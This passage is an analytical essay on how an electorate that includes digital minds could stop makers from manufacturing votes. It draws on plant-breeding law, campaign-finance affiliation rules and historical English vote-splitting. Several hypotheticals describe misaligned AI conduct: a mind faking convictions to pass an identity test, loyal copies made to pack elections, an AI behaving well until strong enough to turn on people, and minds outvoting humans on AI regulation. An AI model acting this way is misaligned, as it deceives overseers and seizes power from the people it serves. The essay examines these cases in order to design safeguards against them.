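A cheat might edit the founder, A, into B, B into C and so on to Z, then present Z as derived from Y rather than from A. Article 14(5) prevents this because derivation can be indirect, so the varieties in between don't break the link to A, and because an essentially derived variety cannot be an initial variety itself. In UPOV's example, anyone selling C needs permission from the breeders of A and C but not from the breeder of B, even though C comes directly from B.

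For voters, every mind from B to Z would share A's vote as long as it kept A's essential characteristics. The 98 copies in the chain that defeated the simplest similarity formula would share one vote if the three political traits they have in common were the essential ones.

Officials compare Z with A, not with Y, so small changes also add up. Z gets its own vote once it has lost A's essential characteristics, even if no single step was large. That is fair to a mind that slowly became someone else, but it makes the boundary awkward, because Y may have to share a vote while Z, one edit later, has a whole one.

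The requirement about the genome leaves a gap. Suppose officials read "predominantly" as at least 90 per cent of founder A's weights, and each generation replaces another 2 per cent. The fifth generation retains 90 per cent, the sixth 88 and the seventh 86. The sixth still counts as derived from A, because its parent comes predominantly from A. On a literal reading the seventh does not count, even if its politics have never changed, because both it and its parent fall below 90 per cent. Officials could close this gap by treating any traceable copying as derivation, since ancestry tests can recognise a model after very heavy retraining.

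### Thresholds and the burden of proof

To judge whether one variety was derived from another, breeders compare the two at chosen points in their DNA, called markers. The seed industry has agreed on similarity thresholds crop by crop, and Bruins (2010) reported several of them for the International Seed Federation in *EDV*.

| Crop | Threshold | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Lettuce | 0.96 | Jaccard |
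| Oilseed rape | 0.85 | Dice |
| Maize | 0.82 | Percentage match |
| Ryegrass | 0.60 | Jaccard |

The thresholds vary partly because some crops are naturally more uniform than others. Cotton varieties had so little genetic diversity that the federation set no threshold and looked at parentage instead.

The numbers also depend on the measure. The Jaccard measure divides the number of markers that both varieties have by the number that at least one has. The Dice measure divides twice the number of shared markers by the sum of the two varieties' totals. If two varieties have 100 markers each and share 90, they score 0.82 on Jaccard and 0.90 on Dice. The type of marker matters too. In its maize guidelines, the International Seed Federation (2014) reported that a threshold of 82 per cent under an older type was equivalent to 91 per cent under a newer one.

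A variety above the similarity threshold is only suspected of being derived from the earlier one. Nelson (2026) explains in *A Strategy to Establish Genetic Similarity (GS) Thresholds* that the burden of proof then shifts to the second breeder, who can answer with the variety's pedigree. Similarity alone doesn't prove derivation because, according to UPOV, breeders who select independently from a common stock for the same qualities can end up with very similar varieties, a process it calls convergent breeding.

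A voting registry could copy this procedure by running an easy similarity test on every applicant and demanding training records only from those it flags. Under the plant rule, the 95 honest lookalikes rejected in the earlier example of 1,000 applicants could still clear themselves.

But they would have to spend time and money doing so. The European seed association Euroseeds (2024) supports shifting the burden but warns that low thresholds would bring more unjustified court cases. Breeders might then avoid using competitors' varieties, even though the law allows it. Makers of digital minds might similarly avoid public models, which would favour companies rich enough to train their own.

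China has adopted a stricter version. According to FAS China's *China Launches Essentially Derived Varieties System with First Set of Ten Crops* (2026), a report by US Department of Agriculture staff in China, the system took effect on 27 July 2026 with similarity thresholds between 85 and 90 per cent. Mutants and gene-edited versions of a single variety will generally count as essentially derived. In other cases that rely on DNA tests, a variety below the threshold is not essentially derived, and one at or above it is unless its breeder proves otherwise. Clear thresholds make decisions quicker, but a cheat can also use them to work out how much editing is enough.

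### How many differences make a new variety?

Courts have had trouble with the similarity half of the test. Overdijk (2013) reviewed three Dutch disputes in *Essentially Derived Varieties*. The easiest was about two freesias with no detectable genetic difference. They matched in 38 of 39 characteristics, and the newer one had a slightly rougher stem. In 2008 a judge ordered its seller to stop marketing it.

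The other two cases concerned gypsophila, a cut flower. Danziger, which owned a variety sold as Million Stars, accused Astée Flowers of deriving Blancanieves from it. Danziger's DNA tests gave similarities of 0.944 and 0.937, while Astée's gave 0.822. A breeders' association has proposed a threshold of 0.90 for ornamental plants, so each side's results supported its own case.

In December 2009 the Court of Appeal in The Hague found this type of DNA test open to objections and 230 to 260 markers too few. It relied on the plants' appearance instead. An official trial had found 17 differences, nine of them in the plant's structure and flowers, which affect a cut flower's value. The court held that an essentially derived variety could differ in only one or a few inheritable characteristics, so Blancanieves did not qualify.

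Danziger had done better in 2007 against another gypsophila, Bambino, which scored 0.91 in its test. The defendant pointed to at least nine visible differences, but a judge in preliminary proceedings dismissed them as irrelevant or insignificant and found infringement. *Explanatory Notes (EXN) on Essentially Derived Varieties (EDV)*, an article from the horticultural trade body AIPH, complains that inconsistent national rulings made such cases too risky to bring.

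UPOV's guidance has since moved away from the Dutch court's limit. Its 2017 notes left open whether a derived variety could have more than "one or very few" differences, and whether mutants always counted, according to AIPH's *EDV rules*. The 2023 notes settle both points in favour of the first breeder. They set no maximum number of differences, allow some to be in essential characteristics, and treat every mutant or gene-edited version of a single variety as predominantly derived from it. Under the 2023 notes, 17 differences would not be enough to keep Blancanieves from counting as a derived variety if, as Danziger claimed, it was made by multiplying the chromosomes of Million Stars.

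Mellor reached the opposite conclusion. Researchers at the University of California had irradiated buds of the Nadorcott mandarin to create Tang Gold. The parties agreed on only two differences: Tang Gold's pollen is essentially sterile, and its fruit stays seedless even after hand pollination. Nadorcott fruit is seedless only if growers net the trees or plant them far from other citrus. Mellor held that seediness and fertile pollen were essential characteristics of Nadorcott because they affect growers so much. Tang Gold had lost both, so it was not essentially derived, though nobody disputed that it came from Nadorcott. Nadorcott's owner considers this reading too narrow and plans to appeal, according to Fruitnet's *Group to fight on after court ruled Asda had not infringed*.

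The disagreement comes from the treaty's first condition, which requires a derived variety to retain the essential characteristics, and its third, which excuses differences caused by the derivation. Asda argued that if courts excused all such differences, every mutant would count as derived, however much it had changed. The EU resolved this by leaving out the words about retaining essential characteristics, and Australia by freeing any derived variety with an important, not just cosmetic, new feature. The three approaches would give these results if applied to minds.

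| Change in an edited copy | UK ruling | EU wording | Australian wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a cosmetic trait | Shares a vote | Shares a vote | Shares a vote |
| Keeps all essential traits and gains an important new one | Shares a vote | Shares a vote | Own vote |
| Loses an essential trait | Own vote | Probably shares a vote | Own vote |

Under the EU wording, the combined definition is close to a pure descent definition, and few edited copies would count as separate from their founder. The UK ruling makes it easier for changed copies to count as separate, but it also lets a maker make a copy count as separate by removing one essential trait.

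### Edits, retraining and merging

The combined rule correctly denies an extra vote to a copy that differs only in something trivial, such as its favourite colour, because the copy still descends from its founder and keeps everything essential. The copy that came to oppose its original while working in a personnel department would get its own vote, which a definition based on descent alone would never allow.

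A cheating lineage has to change something essential in its copies, but it may be able to choose a change that doesn't harm its aims. Suppose officials list ten political views as essential and treat any copy that loses one as separate. A lineage that cares about only one of the ten can keep that view and vary the other nine, which gives 512 combinations. The copies may not even need to differ from each other. Article 14(5) compares a plant variety with the one it came from, so 99 copies that all reversed the same view would all count as separate, because none of them came from another. To catch this, officials would also have to compare the copies with each other.

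They could also require more change. If founders from the same line had to differ from one another on at least five of the ten views, at most six could agree on the question the lineage cared about. But a copy that had sincerely changed its mind on four of the ten would still have to share a vote.

Retraining a mind from scratch gets around the rule. The retrained mind may match an existing voter in every essential trait, but it doesn't descend from that voter, and its maker can prove this with genuine training records. The procedure that clears 95 honest lookalikes would therefore also clear the 50 retrained duplicates in the same example.

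Officials could count distillation as derivation. This would be less likely to pull nearly everyone into one lineage than under a pure descent definition, because a mind that had learned from another would share its vote only if it had also kept the other's essential characteristics. Plant law offers little guidance on whether distillation should count, since Overdijk lists as unsettled whether derivation requires physical use of the first variety. A maker who repeated the original training would still get a separate vote.

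Merging exposes a weakness in this approach that plant breeders have no reason to worry about. According to UPOV, a variety can be predominantly derived from only one initial variety, and offspring of the same cross are not derived from one another, however similar they are. An equal blend of two minds would therefore count as derived from neither, and two allied lineages could make 99 slightly different blends, each with its own vote. Under the cotton guidelines, a variety is suspected of being derived from another when their coefficient of parentage, which estimates shared ancestry, is above 87.5 per cent. A similar limit for minds would miss any blend with at least an eighth of its weights from each parent. A voting rule would have to depart from plant law and make merged minds share their parents' votes.

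### Where plants and minds differ

Plant law relies on the first breeder to complain. UPOV's members don't consider whether a variety is essentially derived when they decide whether to grant a right, and the Convention gives their offices no particular role in the question afterwards. This works because the first breeder loses money when someone sells a disguised copy. In a voting fraud, the founder usually takes part. Each of the other voters loses only a little influence, and none of them has the founder's weights or training records to use as evidence, so officials would have to investigate for themselves.

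Unlike a plant, a digital mind could also fake new convictions to pass the test, or hold them only until it had its vote. Breeders choose a plant's traits to pass a test, as the makers of Tang Gold did when they set out to produce a seedless fruit, but a rose can't show red petals to an inspector and white ones to a customer. Under the combined rule, a copy that changed back would become dependent again, because it still descends from its founder, but only if officials re-examined it.

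The hardest term to transfer is "essential". Courts can ask what growers, sellers and buyers value in a mandarin, and even then the answer depends on whom they ask. A report quoted in the Nadorcott case predicted that consumers would not notice the difference between the two fruits, but the traits that distinguished them were decisive because they mattered to growers. A digital mind's employer might value its skills, its friends might value its humour, and the mind itself might value its memories, but none of these need affect how it votes. If officials counted only political convictions, they would be deciding which opinions make someone a new person. UPOV accepts that a variety's essential characteristics may change over time, but an electorate could hardly let a government revise the list of essential characteristics for minds before each election.

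## Grouping lineages under a common maker or controller

A grouping rule gives lineages one vote between them if they have the same maker or controller, regardless of ancestry or resemblance. It can cover 99 minds retrained from scratch, which a definition based on descent misses because they inherit no weights. The rule relies on evidence such as who ordered and paid for the training runs, and a bill of about $554 million for 99 runs, on the earlier estimate, is hard to hide.

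Having a common controller and having a common maker are separate tests for grouping lineages. A controller can tell a mind how to vote now, and can punish it for disobeying by rewriting its instructions or cutting off its computing power, though the mind can escape that control. A maker decided what the mind was like at the start, and remains its maker even if it has had nothing to do with the mind since.

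Grouping by controller also covers edited copies. It makes takeovers less rewarding, since an outsider who captures three lineages gets one vote instead of three. But captured opponents still lose their votes. If 100 lineages split 40 to 60, one lineage in the minority could seize control of 21 opponents, and its side would win by 40 votes to 39.

If a human voter controls the minds, they would have to share that person's vote. Otherwise, owning one AI would double its owner's influence. But the minds would then lose their say because someone else dominates them. Legislators once used a similar argument against giving votes to servants and the poor, whose masters and landlords could tell them how to vote.

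### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues, who proposed the algorithmic corporations mentioned in the section on merging, have worked out in some detail how the law could identify who is behind an AI. Their subject is liability, where a court needs to know which AI caused harm and who should answer for it.

They distinguish two kinds of identity. Thin identity ties an AI's actions to a human whom the law can hold responsible, much as banks have to identify their customers. Thick identity sorts AIs into lasting agents with coherent goals, so that the law can penalise the agent itself. They think the law needs both, because the people who make and use AIs can't foresee or supervise everything the AIs do.

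Their example of thick identity is a pair of identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin behaves badly. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But suppose each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants. Anna will then confess to Betty's crimes, or transfer her own property to Betty before a court can seize it. To deter this pair, the law has to punish both twins for what either does, which means treating them as one agent.

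This principle works badly for votes. Two strangers who support the same candidate resemble the second pair of twins, since both are content if the candidate wins, whoever's ballot made the difference. Applied strictly, thick identity would count all of a party's supporters as one voter. Grouping agents by their goals lets a court stop them from shifting blame to one another, but an election is supposed to count how many separate people share a goal. Thin identity is more useful to a voting registry, which can use it to identify who is behind a mind without considering what the mind wants.

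### What a liability registry could do for elections

The algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, is meant to provide both kinds of identity. Its human owners would have to disclose who they are, and any change of ownership would take effect only once it was publicly recorded. The AI managing the company would hold a private digital key, and the law would treat anything signed with that key as the company's act. The manager could also issue limited permissions, such as letting one instance spend up to $100. A national registry would list each company's owners and the public keys that match its private ones, so a bank could check a signature in milliseconds without knowing how many AIs were inside the company.

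An election office could borrow much of this. It could check that a ballot came from a registered voter, refuse a second ballot from the same voter, and look up whether one person owned 99 of the companies that had voted. But keeping the permanent record of who authorised each act, which Arbel and colleagues consider an advantage, would mean giving up the secret ballot.

The economic argument from the section on merging applies less well here. The pressure on managers to share control only with like-minded AIs should make each company united, but it doesn't make companies differ from each other, so a maker could own 99 with identical politics. Arbel and his co-authors address a similar worry in a footnote. They point out that registration and capital cost money and that AT&T hasn't set up millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers, but AT&T gets no extra votes for having subsidiaries.

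Some of their replies to objections also depend on AIs not voting. They answer the fear that A-corps would gradually take power from humans by saying that humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. They answer the fear that an AI might behave well until it was strong enough to turn on people by saying that courts could confiscate its company's assets, and that many other A-corps would have reason to resist it. If each company also had a vote, the companies could outvote humans on the regulations, and a lineage would want to create many companies to gain votes. Courts would also find it harder to undo an election result than to confiscate a company's assets.

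### Affiliated committees in American law

American campaign finance law has long had a grouping rule for political contributions. Federal law limits how much a political committee may give a candidate. Without the grouping rule, someone with 20 committees could give $100,000 if the limit were $5,000. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Contribution limitations for affiliated committees and political party committees; transfers* counts the contributions of affiliated committees as if they came from one. Committees are affiliated if the same corporation, union, person or group "established, financed, maintained or controlled" them.

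Some groupings are automatic, such as a corporation with its subsidiaries or a national union with its local branches. In other cases, the Federal Election Commission weighs ten factors, which the table combines into six.

| What the commission looks for | Possible equivalent for lineages |
|---|---|
| A controlling interest in another committee's sponsor | Owning the company that runs a mind |
| Power over its governance or its officers | Power to retrain a mind or rewrite its instructions |
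| Shared or former members, officers or staff | The same instances working for both lineages |
| Large or regular funding, given directly or arranged | Paying for a mind's computing time |
| An active or significant role in setting it up | Ordering a mind's training |
| Similar contributions or contributors | Similar political donations |

The list is open-ended, and the commission considers each factor in light of the whole relationship. A cheat therefore can't edit a mind until it falls just below a published threshold, as it could under a similarity test, but an honest mind also can't be sure how the commission will classify it.

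Under special rules for political parties, a party's national committee and its state committees have separate contribution limits. A local committee is presumed to share its state committee's limit, but it can overcome this presumption if it has received no money from other parts of the party and doesn't coordinate its contributions with them. Local committees can ask the Federal Election Commission (FEC) for an advisory opinion on their independence.

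People have still found ways around the limits. Many politicians have a "leadership PAC", a political committee associated with them but separate from their campaign. The FEC (2003) adopted rules that treat these committees as unaffiliated with the campaign, though some of their spending counts as a contribution to the candidate. In its *Letter to FEC Assistant General Counsel Amy Rothstein*, the advocacy group Demos complains about super PACs that support a single candidate. A super PAC can raise unlimited sums as long as it spends them independently of the candidate. Donors can reasonably expect much of their money to help their chosen candidate, even though the candidate has no formal control over it.

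Mistakes about affiliation would matter more in voting than in campaign finance. If the commission wrongly groups two committees, they can give less money to candidates, but everyone who belongs to them still has a vote. A registry that wrongly grouped two lineages would take away half of each one's vote.

### Votes made by dividing land

English law has dealt directly with manufactured voters. For centuries, a man could vote in county elections if he owned freehold property worth 40 shillings a year. A landowner who wanted more votes could divide an estate into plots of that value and transfer them to people who would vote as he wished. These votes became known as faggot votes. The word "faggot", which meant a bundle of firewood, had also come to mean someone added to a military roll to make up the numbers.

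Parliament legislated against the practice in 1696, in an act officially titled the *Parliamentary Elections Act 1695*. The Act used three tests, each of which has a counterpart for digital minds. Trustees and mortgagees could vote for a property only if they actually possessed it or received its rents, a test of who really benefits. The Act voided any transfer made "in order to multiply Voices", a test of motive. It also limited each house to one vote, regardless of motive.

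The practice continued after the Act. In 1712 Parliament passed *An Act for the more effectual preventing fraudulent conveyances*, again aimed at people who multiplied county votes. Later in the century, landowners were still transferring freeholds just before an election and taking them back straight afterwards.

The Reform Act of 1832 introduced an annual register of voters. Salmon (2026), in *Who could vote?*, explains that county freeholders had to own their property for six months before they could register, unless they had acquired it through inheritance, marriage or an office. They didn't have to live in the county, and their property didn't have to be land in the ordinary sense. Church pews, burial plots and shares in gasworks could all qualify. An 1846 inquiry identified almost 600 kinds of freehold qualification.

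The Anti-Corn-Law League, which campaigned against duties on imported grain, used the 40-shilling rule to create several thousand voters, according to *Aspects of Chartism* (2007). Its leader Richard Cobden urged parents to buy freeholds for their sons. Court rulings in 1845 and 1846 upheld such votes. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, a speaker in the House of Lords complained in February 1846 that the League was worse than the Duke of Bedford, who had created more votes on his Huntingdonshire property than belonged to it, "though still within the range of law".

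The two cases look alike under a test of motive, because the duke and the League both wanted more votes for their side. They may look quite different under a test of control, because a man whose father had bought him a freehold could vote against the League and keep the freehold, while a duke's tenant might have had a lot to lose by voting against him.

By 1880 party organisers no longer needed to control the voters they created. Parliament had introduced the secret ballot in 1872, so nobody could check how a manufactured voter had voted. Yet in February 1880 The Spectator relayed a report in the *Scotsman* that the Conservatives had created 260 faggot votes in the Scottish county of Midlothian to keep out William Gladstone, the former Liberal prime minister. The voters included respectable landowners and a clergyman from Devon, who evidently thought this was fair electioneering. The organisers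 presumably chose people who already agreed with them.

Gladstone won by 1,579 votes to 1,368, according to the UK Parliament's *UK general election results 1832–2019*. His majority of 211 was smaller than the number of votes his opponents had reportedly created. The Liberal Democrat History Group acknowledges that his own side had created votes too.

Parliament tightened the law for boroughs in 1867 and for counties in 1884, but let the faggot voters already on the register keep their votes for life. The practice became pointless in 1918, when men no longer needed property to vote. Removing the property requirement worked because landowners couldn't create new adults the way they could divide an estate. It wouldn't help with digital minds, because their makers can create more of them.

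### Preferences that outlast control

A maker of digital minds can do what the organisers in Midlothian did, but doesn't have to search for people who agree. It can train 99 minds from scratch to care strongly about one cause, give each of them enough money to live on, sell its shares in the companies that run them, destroy its passwords and never contact them again. The minds would vote for the cause because they believed in it, and an investigator looking for control would find no orders, payments or threats.

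Most of the American factors would not apply to these minds. After a few years nobody would be funding or directing them, and they might never have met. The only factors left would be the maker's role in creating them and their similar politics, and people who support the same party also have similar politics.

Giving up control of a digital mind does carry risks for its maker. Arbel and colleagues describe how an AI's goals emerge from its training data, rewards, instructions and surroundings, and don't reliably match what the developer intended. They compare this to a puppy that learns not to urinate in the living room and concludes that the bedroom is allowed. A maker who keeps control can retrain a mind that learned the wrong lesson, but one who has given up control can't stop it from voting for the other side.

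The minds' loyalty may also fade with experience. If 5 per cent of the remaining loyalists changed sides each year, about 94 of the 99 would still support the cause after one year and 59 after ten. Those losses might ruin a plan to govern for a generation, but 94 reliable votes are plenty for someone trying to win the next election.

These voters may also be legitimate, since they are sincere and nobody can coerce them. But the earlier objection to retrained minds still applies, even after the maker has gone, because one maker chose the opinions of 99 adults at once.

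### Grouping by maker

A rule that groups minds by maker closes this gap. The 99 minds share one vote because the same maker built them, and the maker can't change who built them by selling shares or destroying passwords.

The rule has to define a maker broadly enough to include whoever pays for the training. Otherwise a lineage could commission one mind from each of 99 small firms. Companies could also set up subsidiaries to build their minds, so something like the affiliation rules has to apply to makers too. If only the immediate maker counts, a company can also build 99 minds and have each of them build one more. The second 99 would then get 99 votes, because each has a different maker. To prevent this, officials would have to trace each mind back to the first company in the chain. But after enough generations, a handful of early companies might count as the makers of nearly every digital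 mind alive.

Grouping lineages by maker would severely underrepresent honest minds from large companies. Suppose four companies have built 10,000 lineages between them, and 50 hobbyists have built one each. The companies' 10,000 lineages would share four votes, while the hobbyists' 50 lineages would get 50. Two digital minds from the same company, one working as a nurse and the other as an accountant, might have different training and nothing in common politically. They would still have to share a vote with thousands of strangers because of a purchase someone made before either of them existed.

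Grouping lineages by maker would also hurt the minds that had rejected their maker's views. If a maker built 100 minds and 40 of them rejected its views, the other 60 would decide the shared vote, and the 40 would have no more influence than if they had stayed loyal.

A less strict version could copy the American rule for local party committees. Minds with the same maker would share a vote unless they could show that they took no money from one another or from the maker and didn't coordinate their politics. The nurse and the accountant could then have separate votes, but so could the 99 loyalists, because they need neither money nor instructions to stay loyal.

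Officials could try to separate them by asking whether the maker had planted political preferences on purpose. But all training gives a mind some values, and a company that trains its products to be kind and honest will probably affect how they vote. Intention is also hard to detect in the training data, since in the experiments on subliminal learning, models passed on a preference through text that never mentioned it. The inquiry would then depend on establishing what the maker wanted, and the Act of 1696 ran into difficulty over the same question.

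### Families, parties and unwanted gifts

Two companies might build identical sets of 99 minds, one because it needed staff and the other because it wanted votes. A rule about motive would treat the two sets differently, but companies that wanted votes would quickly learn to write convincing business plans. Officials would have to read private correspondence and question employees to tell the companies apart. A government could use those powers against makers whose minds tended to vote for the opposition.

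A rule about control is less intrusive, but it can catch ordinary relationships. Many married couples pool their money, make decisions together and donate to the same causes. If they were American political committees, they would struggle to prove they were unaffiliated. A party that paid for its members' computing time, or a lineage that supported a struggling offshoot, would look much the same. Minds might have to keep their distance from friends and allies to protect their votes.

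Poor minds would have the most to lose. After 1832, English borough voters were disqualified if they had received poor relief in the previous year, and Salmon notes that even a free vaccination could disqualify a man. If help with computing bills counted as control, a mind that couldn't pay its own bills would have to choose between accepting charity and keeping its vote.

An enemy could also exploit a rule that groups lineages by who funds them. A rich lineage facing 60 opponents could send each of them money every month, then report that all 60 had the same funder. If officials grouped them, its opponents would share one vote. The rule would therefore have to ignore gifts that the recipients hadn't accepted, and probably also gifts too small to influence anyone.

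### Hidden owners

Grouping by controller works only if officials can find the controller. Arbel and colleagues note that many American states let people form a limited liability company without saying who owns it, and that federal reporting rules currently exempt companies created in the United States. They doubt that market pressure will lead owners to identify themselves, because some people who deal with an AI also prefer secrecy. In a voting fraud, both the maker and the minds would prefer secrecy.

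On 29 May 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to allow "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents. The same three authors discuss it in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*. Such a company would have to include the word "Automatizada" in its name and would be liable, with its own assets, for harm its agents cause. But the bill contains no digital keys, no registry of the kind the three authors propose and no duty to disclose the ultimate owners. An election office could tell from their names that 99 companies were run by AIs, but not that one person owned them all.

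Compulsory disclosure would make simple concealment riskier. It would do less against a maker who gave one digital mind to each of 99 friends, with an unwritten understanding about how the minds would vote. Each friend could truthfully declare that they owned the mind outright, and a registry would have no evidence of the understanding to record.

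## Making a new lineage slow or costly to found

Officials may never find out if a maker hands 99 loyal minds to 99 friends, but they could make founding any lineage so slow or expensive that nobody would do it just to gain a vote.

RogerDearnaley, who suggested in *3. Uploading* that uploads should share the vote of the human they came from, proposed a standard in a December 2025 forum comment for copies that have diverged by living different lives and for wholly new uploads generated by an AI. Under this standard, no way of making a voter should be much faster, cheaper or more predictable in its results than having a child and raising it to share one's views until it turns eighteen. Any easier method would let people pack the electorate again. Making such minds could stay legal, as long as it was slow, expensive and uncertain enough that they didn't outcompete humans.

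The earlier post similarly proposes that society either forbid other digital advantages, such as running faster or merging, or attach drawbacks and controls to them, such as close supervision or a loss of mental privacy. The series began as world-building for an unpublished science-fiction trilogy, as RogerDearnaley and Seth Herd discuss in *After Alignment*. The standard for new voters is only a few sentences long and doesn't specify how officials would apply it.

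### Comparing a new mind with a child

An eighteen-year delay would stop anyone from making 99 supporters in time for the next election, but it wouldn't limit how many they made. A couple can raise only a few children in eighteen years, while a maker with enough hardware could start a million minds on the same day and register them all eighteen years later. To match the limits of human reproduction, the rule would also have to cap the number of minds per maker, so officials would again have to work out who made each mind.

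The condition about cost is easier to meet at first. If raising a child costs $300,000, a mind trained from scratch meets the condition, because training costs almost 19 times as much at the earlier estimate of $5.6 million. An edited copy fails because it costs almost nothing. But parents spend the $300,000 because they want a child, and most would still want one if children never voted. A company may similarly want a new mind for its work and recover the whole cost of training from customers, in which case the vote costs it nothing. Officials would have to compare net costs, which depend on what each mind will earn.

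Predictability matters because a mind that votes against its maker cancels out one that votes as planned. If each new mind agrees with its maker on a ballot question with probability a, it adds 2a − 1 votes to the maker's lead on average. Each vote gained therefore costs the price of one mind divided by 2a − 1.

| Chance that a new mind agrees with its maker | Cost per vote gained, at $5.6 million a mind |
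|---|---|
| 100% | $5.6 million |
| 75% | $11.2 million |
| 55% | $56 million |
| 50% | No number of minds is enough |

A maker gains nothing on average from minds that agree with it half the time, even if it can make them instantly and for free. Such minds could still outnumber the human voters, which is part of what RogerDearnaley wants to prevent, but no one could use them to win a particular election.

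A maker can get around unpredictability by choosing which new minds to register. If three-quarters of them turned out loyal and the rest hostile, it would need about 198 for a net gain of 99 votes. If it could question them first and leave the hostile ones off the register, it would need only 132. Parents can't screen their children this way. Officials could prevent such screening by registering every mind automatically when it was old enough, but only if they knew about every mind in training.

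It would be just as hard to say how predictable a child is. Children often share their parents' politics, and some parents are much better than others at passing them on. A company might fail the test because it reliably trained its minds to be honest and kind.

### When a false founder pays

A lineage gains by founding a false lineage if

V > C + qP,

where V is the value of one more vote to the lineage, C is the net cost of making and registering the false founder, q is the chance that officials catch it, and P is what the lineage then loses, including the vote itself.

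Suppose control of the next government is worth $200 million to the large lineage in the electorate of 100, or about $2 million for each of the 99 false founders it needs. At $5.6 million each, the founders cost $554 million, so the plan loses money even if nobody is caught. If the cost of training a mind falls tenfold while the voters and rules stay the same, the founders cost about $55 million and the plan makes a profit of $145 million.

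To deter the lineage after the price falls, officials need the chance of catching a false founder (q) times the penalty (P) to be at least $1.46 million per founder. The penalty must therefore be at least $14.6 million if they catch one false founder in ten, and $146 million if they catch one in a hundred. A maker who has put each founder in a separate company with no assets will never pay $146 million.

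Officials could instead charge every founder a fee of $5.04 million, which would bring the price of a vote back to $5.6 million. But an honest newcomer would then pay nine times as much to register as its maker had paid to train it. The fee would also have to rise every time training became cheaper.

The rule may help make cheating cheaper. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) points out that decisions meant to curb gaming can change what gaming costs later. If a registry gave votes only to minds trained from scratch with full records, companies might start selling that training and record-keeping, and competition would lower the price.

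A larger fraud is more likely to be at least partly discovered. If officials have an independent 5 per cent chance of catching each of 99 false founders, they have a 99.4 per cent chance of catching at least one. That could deter the maker if one discovery led officials to the other 98, but a careful maker would prevent this by using different companies and destroying the records that connect them.

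### Bonds and quotas

Shulman and Bostrom mentioned bonds to address a different problem, the cost of supporting offspring. In their example, people can make a baby from garden debris every few minutes, and prospective parents would have to deposit enough money to meet their offspring's needs. A commenter in the 2013 LessWrong thread worried about the same problem with ems. If the state guarantees every em a minimum standard of living, someone content to live at that level could make as many copies as possible, and the government would have to pay for them or collapse.

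A voting bond could serve both purposes. The maker would deposit money when it founded a lineage, and part of the deposit would pay the new mind's computing bills if the mind ran short. A mind that could pay its bills would have less reason to merge with a rich lineage in exchange for support. The maker would lose the rest if the founder turned out to be false. Officials would already have the money, so the maker couldn't avoid the penalty by emptying a company's bank account.

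But even a bond that is returned costs the maker money. Depositing $10 million for ten years costs $2.6 million in present value for a maker who can borrow at 3 per cent a year, and $7.5 million for one who has to borrow at 15 per cent, so an honest maker with poor credit can pay almost three times as much as a rich cheat. The bond also deters fraud only if officials can prove it, which they can't do with loyal minds that receive no orders.

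A quota on new votes doesn't depend on proof. If an electorate of 100 lineages granted only two new votes a year, a cheat who won all of them would still take 50 years to gain 99 votes. Shulman and Bostrom suggest permits to reproduce, but a voting quota can be much less restrictive because it only needs to limit new votes. Anyone could still make as many minds as they liked, and the government wouldn't have to control every piece of hardware that could run a mind, which another commenter in the thread feared licences to copy would require.

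Officials would still have to decide who got the two votes. An auction would sell them to the richest applicants, including the cheat. In a lottery, a lineage could enter 990 false founders against ten honest newcomers and win 99 per cent of the votes on average. Each newcomer would then have a one in 500 chance of winning a vote each year. Limiting each maker to one ticket would help, but makers who hid their identity could evade the limit as easily as they evade a grouping rule.

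The existing electorate would also have a strong incentive to set the quota at zero. It might be fairer to tie the quota to the number of humans who come of age each year, so that digital voters didn't lose influence just because the human population was growing. This would prevent a sudden takeover while still admitting some newcomers, though who got in would depend partly on luck or money.

### How long is eighteen years?

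The commenter who first suggested a waiting period in 2013 wanted to give copies time to diverge. The commenter added that the idea "no doubt has its own problems" but was good enough for science fiction. Another comment in the thread compared it to how parents can teach their values to children, who can't vote for eighteen years.

Many countries make adult immigrants live there for several years before they can become citizens and vote, even though most arrive with political opinions. So a delay for adult digital minds passes Shulman and Bostrom's test of whether we would accept the same arrangement for humans, at least if it is reasonably short.

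A delay has less effect on a patient cheat. Someone who started 99 minds every year would gain no voters for the first eighteen years and 99 a year after that. The wait increases the cost of a vote only if the minds cost more to keep than they earn.

Their loyalty could also weaken over time. If 5 per cent of the remaining loyalists changed sides each year, as in the earlier example, only about 39 of 99 would still support the maker's cause after eighteen years. The other 60 would vote against it, so the plan would do the cause more harm than good. But a maker can switch its minds off for the whole period and restart them on election day with their opinions intact. A paused mind also costs very little to keep, because it needs storage but no computing time.

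Officials could prevent this by counting only the time a mind has experienced. But Shulman and Bostrom say digital minds may think thousands of times faster than humans, perhaps even millions. They argue that subjective time is the right measure of how much someone gains from a longer life. If it also determined when a mind could vote, a mind running a thousand times faster than a human would complete its eighteen years in less than a week.

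| How the new mind runs | Time it experiences in 18 calendar years | Calendar time needed to experience 18 years |
|---|---|---|
| Paused | None | It never finishes |
| At human speed | 18 years | 18 years |
| A thousand times faster | 18,000 years | 6.6 days |

Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate that, at first, doubling a mind's speed would take about twice the hardware budget. If so, eighteen years of experience would cost about the same at any speed, and a rich maker could pay to fit them all into one week. A commenter in the 2013 thread similarly objected that giving fast ems more votes would give more power to anyone who could buy speed.

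Requiring eighteen years on both clocks closes these two loopholes, because a paused mind gains no experience and a fast mind still has to wait eighteen calendar years. But an honest mind that runs a thousand times faster than a human would have to live for 18,000 subjective years without a vote, or slow down and perhaps lose its job.

Many digital minds might not live long enough to vote under an eighteen-year rule. Shulman and Bostrom expect that if current software practices continued, companies would often erase obsolete minds and replace them with newer ones that earned more on the same hardware. Minds that were mature from the start and able to live for a very long time could therefore have very short lives. If most lasted two years, the rule would exclude almost all of them, including those with the strongest reason to vote against being erased.

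### Splitting votes in the East India Company

In the eighteenth century, Parliament tried a waiting period and a higher price for voting in the East India Company, a trading company that had also become a power in India. Its stockholders voted at a meeting called the General Court, and before 1773 anyone with at least £500 of stock could take part in the vote (Bowen 1991, *The ‘Little Parliament’*).

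A stockholder with £10,000 had the same single vote as one with £500, much as a lineage of 1,000 has the same single vote as a lone mind. So wealthy holders had the same reason to split. Someone who kept £500 and transferred £500 to each of 19 friends could control 20 votes instead of one. The friends only had to hold the stock briefly, because even someone who had owned it for an hour could vote, and they could give it back afterwards.

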